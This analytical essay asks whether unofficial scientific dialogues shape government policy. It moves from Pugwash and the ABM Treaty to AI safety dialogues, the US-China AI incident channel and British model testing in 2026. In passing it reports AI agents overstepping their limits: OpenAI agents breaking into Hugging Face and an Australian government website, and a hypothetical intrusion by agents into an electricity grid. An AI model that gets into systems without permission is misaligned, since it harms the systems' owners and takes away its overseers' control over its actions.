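A government has reason to doubt what a rival says about a dangerous accident, and even more reason to doubt the rival's safety advice. The best historical evidence that meetings can overcome these doubts comes from the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists spent years discussing nuclear weapons before their governments agreed to limit them.

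### Scientists and the missile treaty

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both Cold War blocs and elsewhere met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences became regular, and in the 1960s the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty organised a smaller Soviet-American group. The political scientists Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), and Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argue that such contacts helped shape the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed each superpower to defend at most two sites against incoming missiles.

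The idea behind the treaty was that defences could make both sides less safe. If one superpower could stop half of its rival's missiles, the rival could restore its threat by building twice as many. Both would have spent heavily, and there would be more missiles in the world.

Adler traces this idea to American strategists and scientists who developed it around 1960. Some soon held official posts. Jerome Wiesner, for example, attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. In January 1964 Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The Soviets there were unconvinced, but they kept hearing the argument from Americans they had come to know. Some of the Soviet participants, such as Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences,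 could take it to senior officials.

Evangelista thinks the structure of the Soviet state made this access valuable. Few people could reach the Soviet leaders, but anyone who persuaded them could change policy quickly. American scientists got a hearing more easily but had to compete with more people for influence.

The Soviet position still took years to change. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected the American case for limiting missile defences, which he considered moral because they saved lives. A year later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits.

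Sceptics can explain this change without crediting the scientists. In September 1967 the United States announced that it would build its own missile defence, so Soviet leaders faced a race against a richer country with better electronics. Their own system around Moscow was expensive and unreliable. Each side could count the other's launch sites by satellite, so neither had to rely on the other's word. The Soviet authorities also decided which scientists could travel, and may have sent people whose views they already shared. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, could not attend Pugwash meetings, yet in July 1967 he urged the leadership to accept a freeze on missile defences.

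Cost and fear explain why Soviet leaders wanted to avoid an arms race, but they explain less well why the leaders came to see missile defences as part of the problem, when Kosygin had thought them harmless. The meetings probably helped to supply that reasoning, and the leaders used it once it suited their interests. Still, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not bind either side for good. The Soviet Union violated it by building a large radar in Siberia, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

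### What evaluators of unofficial talks can measure

Diplomats call formal talks between governments track one. In track two talks, such as the Pugwash conferences, scholars, scientists and former officials speak only for themselves. In track 1.5, serving officials join them in a private capacity. Officials in track one can commit their governments but have to follow instructions. Participants in track two can try out an idea that no official could yet propose, but they have to find someone in power to adopt it.

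Dalia Dassa Kaye studied such talks in the Middle East and South Asia for the research organisation RAND in *Talking to the Enemy* (2007). She looked for effects on participants' views, debate in their home countries, and official policy. An evaluator can measure changes in participants' views fairly well by interviewing them before and after, although people who enjoyed a dialogue may exaggerate what they learned. Articles and speeches give some evidence of changes in domestic debate.

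Effects on policy are much harder to assess. Participants often promise confidentiality, and officials rarely say where they got an idea. The effects can also take longer to appear than funders are willing to wait. Eight years passed between the Udaipur conference and the ABM Treaty, so an evaluator reporting in 1966 would have found that the Soviet participants disagreed with limiting missile defenses and that their government was still building them.

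### Scientists' statements on AI

The closest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Xue Lan, who chairs a Chinese government committee of experts on AI governance. Meetings took place near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

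In Beijing the scientists agreed on "red lines" for AI systems, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Two months later, ministers at the Seoul summit warned of AI that replicates "without explicit human approval or permission". The similar wording suggests that someone who worked on the ministers' text had read the scientists' text, although both could have drawn on an earlier source. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union supported the ministers' statement. China took part in the meeting but did not endorse the statement, so even if the scientists' wording influenced it, the rival governments did not both adopt that wording.

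In Venice, the scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents. Two years later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. This resembles the route from Pugwash to the ABM Treaty, and the scientists included people with access to both governments. But officials had reason enough to talk without the Venice statement. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the agreement, and Australia had just disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website.

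The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a larger meeting in April 2025. Singapore's government hosted more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American developers and Chinese universities. They agreed on a list of research problems in three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them after release. They also argued that rivals can share some of this work without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. This fits the Nanchang experiment, in which managers shared news freely when it could not help a competitor.

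The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that nobody is required to follow. Singapore has promoted it, but this is little evidence of influence because Singapore's government organised the meeting. A call for research proposals in Washington or Beijing that cited the Consensus and funded work on its listed problems would be much better evidence.

### Fewer signatures, and separate meetings

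Support for official declarations has depended heavily on who was in office. The United States, Britain and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China and India, signed the statement from the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little about national security. The new American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

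The summits' titles changed too, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. A host can choose a title to suit its own interests, so the change alone is weak evidence. But companies also committed to less on safety in New Delhi than in Seoul. The American, British and Chinese governments all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a voluntary text largely about access, growth and skills. Governments can evidently still sign the same document when it avoids the issues they disagree on.

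The United Nations offers a forum that both rivals can attend. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had limited the Dialogue to non-military AI and decided it would end in a summary by its co-chairs, so it could produce at most an agreed text, the second level of effect. The American government opposes this kind of global governance. In February 2026 it and one other government voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, while 117 voted in favour.

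Elsewhere, the United States and China were building up different forums. China is not a member of the G7, whose leaders met technology executives in June 2026. In 2025 it had proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organisation. Brookings, a Washington think tank, titled its briefing for a dialogue on 23 July 2026 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

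American and Chinese officials had already held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not hold a second before President Biden left office. The new dialogue grew out of trade talks. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative in New York on 20 September 2026, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). China's commerce ministry said this was the first time the two sides had discussed AI within the trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

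Days later, the two presidents agreed in Washington to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. The White House said that both leaders had accepted Trump's term "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to use "AI".

The Chinese side expected to leave the details until November because the New York talks had been short of time, according to *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary carried by Wallstreetcn. The commentator wanted the governments to define a serious risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a side failed to report one. The commentator had talked to people at the centre of the two countries' track-two dialogues and to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. These conversations are a small sign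 that ideas from unofficial talks were circulating near the official ones, but they do not show that negotiators used them.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff. Triolo would expect a notice when an AI agent gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, a threshold that would leave out near misses.

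The receiving government also has to believe the notice. Suppose China discovers American AI agents in its electricity grid and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack. Washington calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would make that call after 90 per cent of accidents, but also after 60 per cent of attacks, the chance of an attack falls only to (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 22 per cent. Now suppose Washington also sends test records, which it could fake convincingly after only 10 per cent of attacks. The chance then falls to about 5 per cent. The channel could be far more useful if technical staff had already agreed on what such records should contain, but the records might also reveal how an American company builds its agents.

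### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

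The presidents discussed AI in November, but it is not clear whether the promised exchange between their officials took place. According to a Taiwanese newspaper report, udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, both sides had confirmed the exchange for 27 November. A photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, described it as due that month. Neither government is known to have announced a result or said that the alert channel was working.

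Bessent says the presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the Chinese account mentions human control only in general and no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article adds that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The principle has outlasted a change of American president, and in Bessent's version it now covers more than nuclear weapons, but leaders can repeat such a principle for years without changing any weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it.

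The dialogue continued even after the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, and the presidents met three days later. The Treasury, which Bessent heads, helped write that rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Because the same officials handle trade and AI, the governments can exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, which Verdier thought specialist networks could rarely do. But a quarrel over chips could also end the safety talks, and a trade negotiation meets few of Checkel's conditions for persuasion.

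### Washington and the British testers

Political pressure can also interrupt technical work between allies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

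UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports two occasions within a month when Anthropic did not submit a model.

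In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the American government. The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not name every model. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so access to Argon does not show that Washington had withdrawn the request or that British testers had received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident about future access but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

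### Which exchanges outlast a change in politics

Organisers of technical meetings often hope that specialists will keep working together when their leaders fall out, as some did in the Cold War. US-Soviet relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, yet a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences began regular arms-control talks with Soviet scientists in 1981. In 1986 a private American group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, with the Soviet Academy's help, to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban. But that project needed permission from the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a ban.

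The record in AI is short and mixed:

| Exchange | Change in politics | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | New US government in 2025 | The United States refused the Paris text, then endorsed a different one in New Delhi |
| Official US-China talks in Geneva | New US government in 2025 | No second round, and a new dialogue through the trade talks in 2026 |
| US-China principle of human control | New US government in 2025 | Restated in November 2026, with no published rules |
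| Testing methods in the Network | New US government in 2025 | The United States missed the July 2025 exercise but hosted the members that December |
| British tests of American models | US request in September 2026 | No access to Mythos 5.1, but tests of Gemini 4 Argon by October |

Work on testing methods has lasted somewhat better than the declarations. The US institute kept working with the Network even as governments dropped "safety" from the names of both, and it supplied much of the Network's written guidance. This success is limited because China is not a member and most members are American allies. Access to models has been less reliable than cooperation on methods. A government loses little when its specialists explain how to count attempts in a hacking test, but it may fear losing a military advantage when a foreign team examines an unreleased model. The low risk of some exchanges,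 rather than their technical content, may therefore explain why they survive.

The incident channel could help separate these explanations, because it is both technical and sensitive. The American-Chinese trade truce comes up for renewal in January 2027, and The Straits Times expected tension to rise before then. If the truce lapses and the leaders stop meeting, an investigator with access to the channel's messages could check whether technical staff on both sides still reported intrusions by AI agents and sent usable records with them. The investigator would also need each government's internal rules on reporting incidents from before and after the talks. If the messages continued, and both governments had adopted a definition of an incident that neither used before their officials met, a shared norm would have outlasted the political agreement behind it. If the staff stopped answering when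 the trade talks broke down, the channel would have depended on the leaders' goodwill as much as any declaration does.
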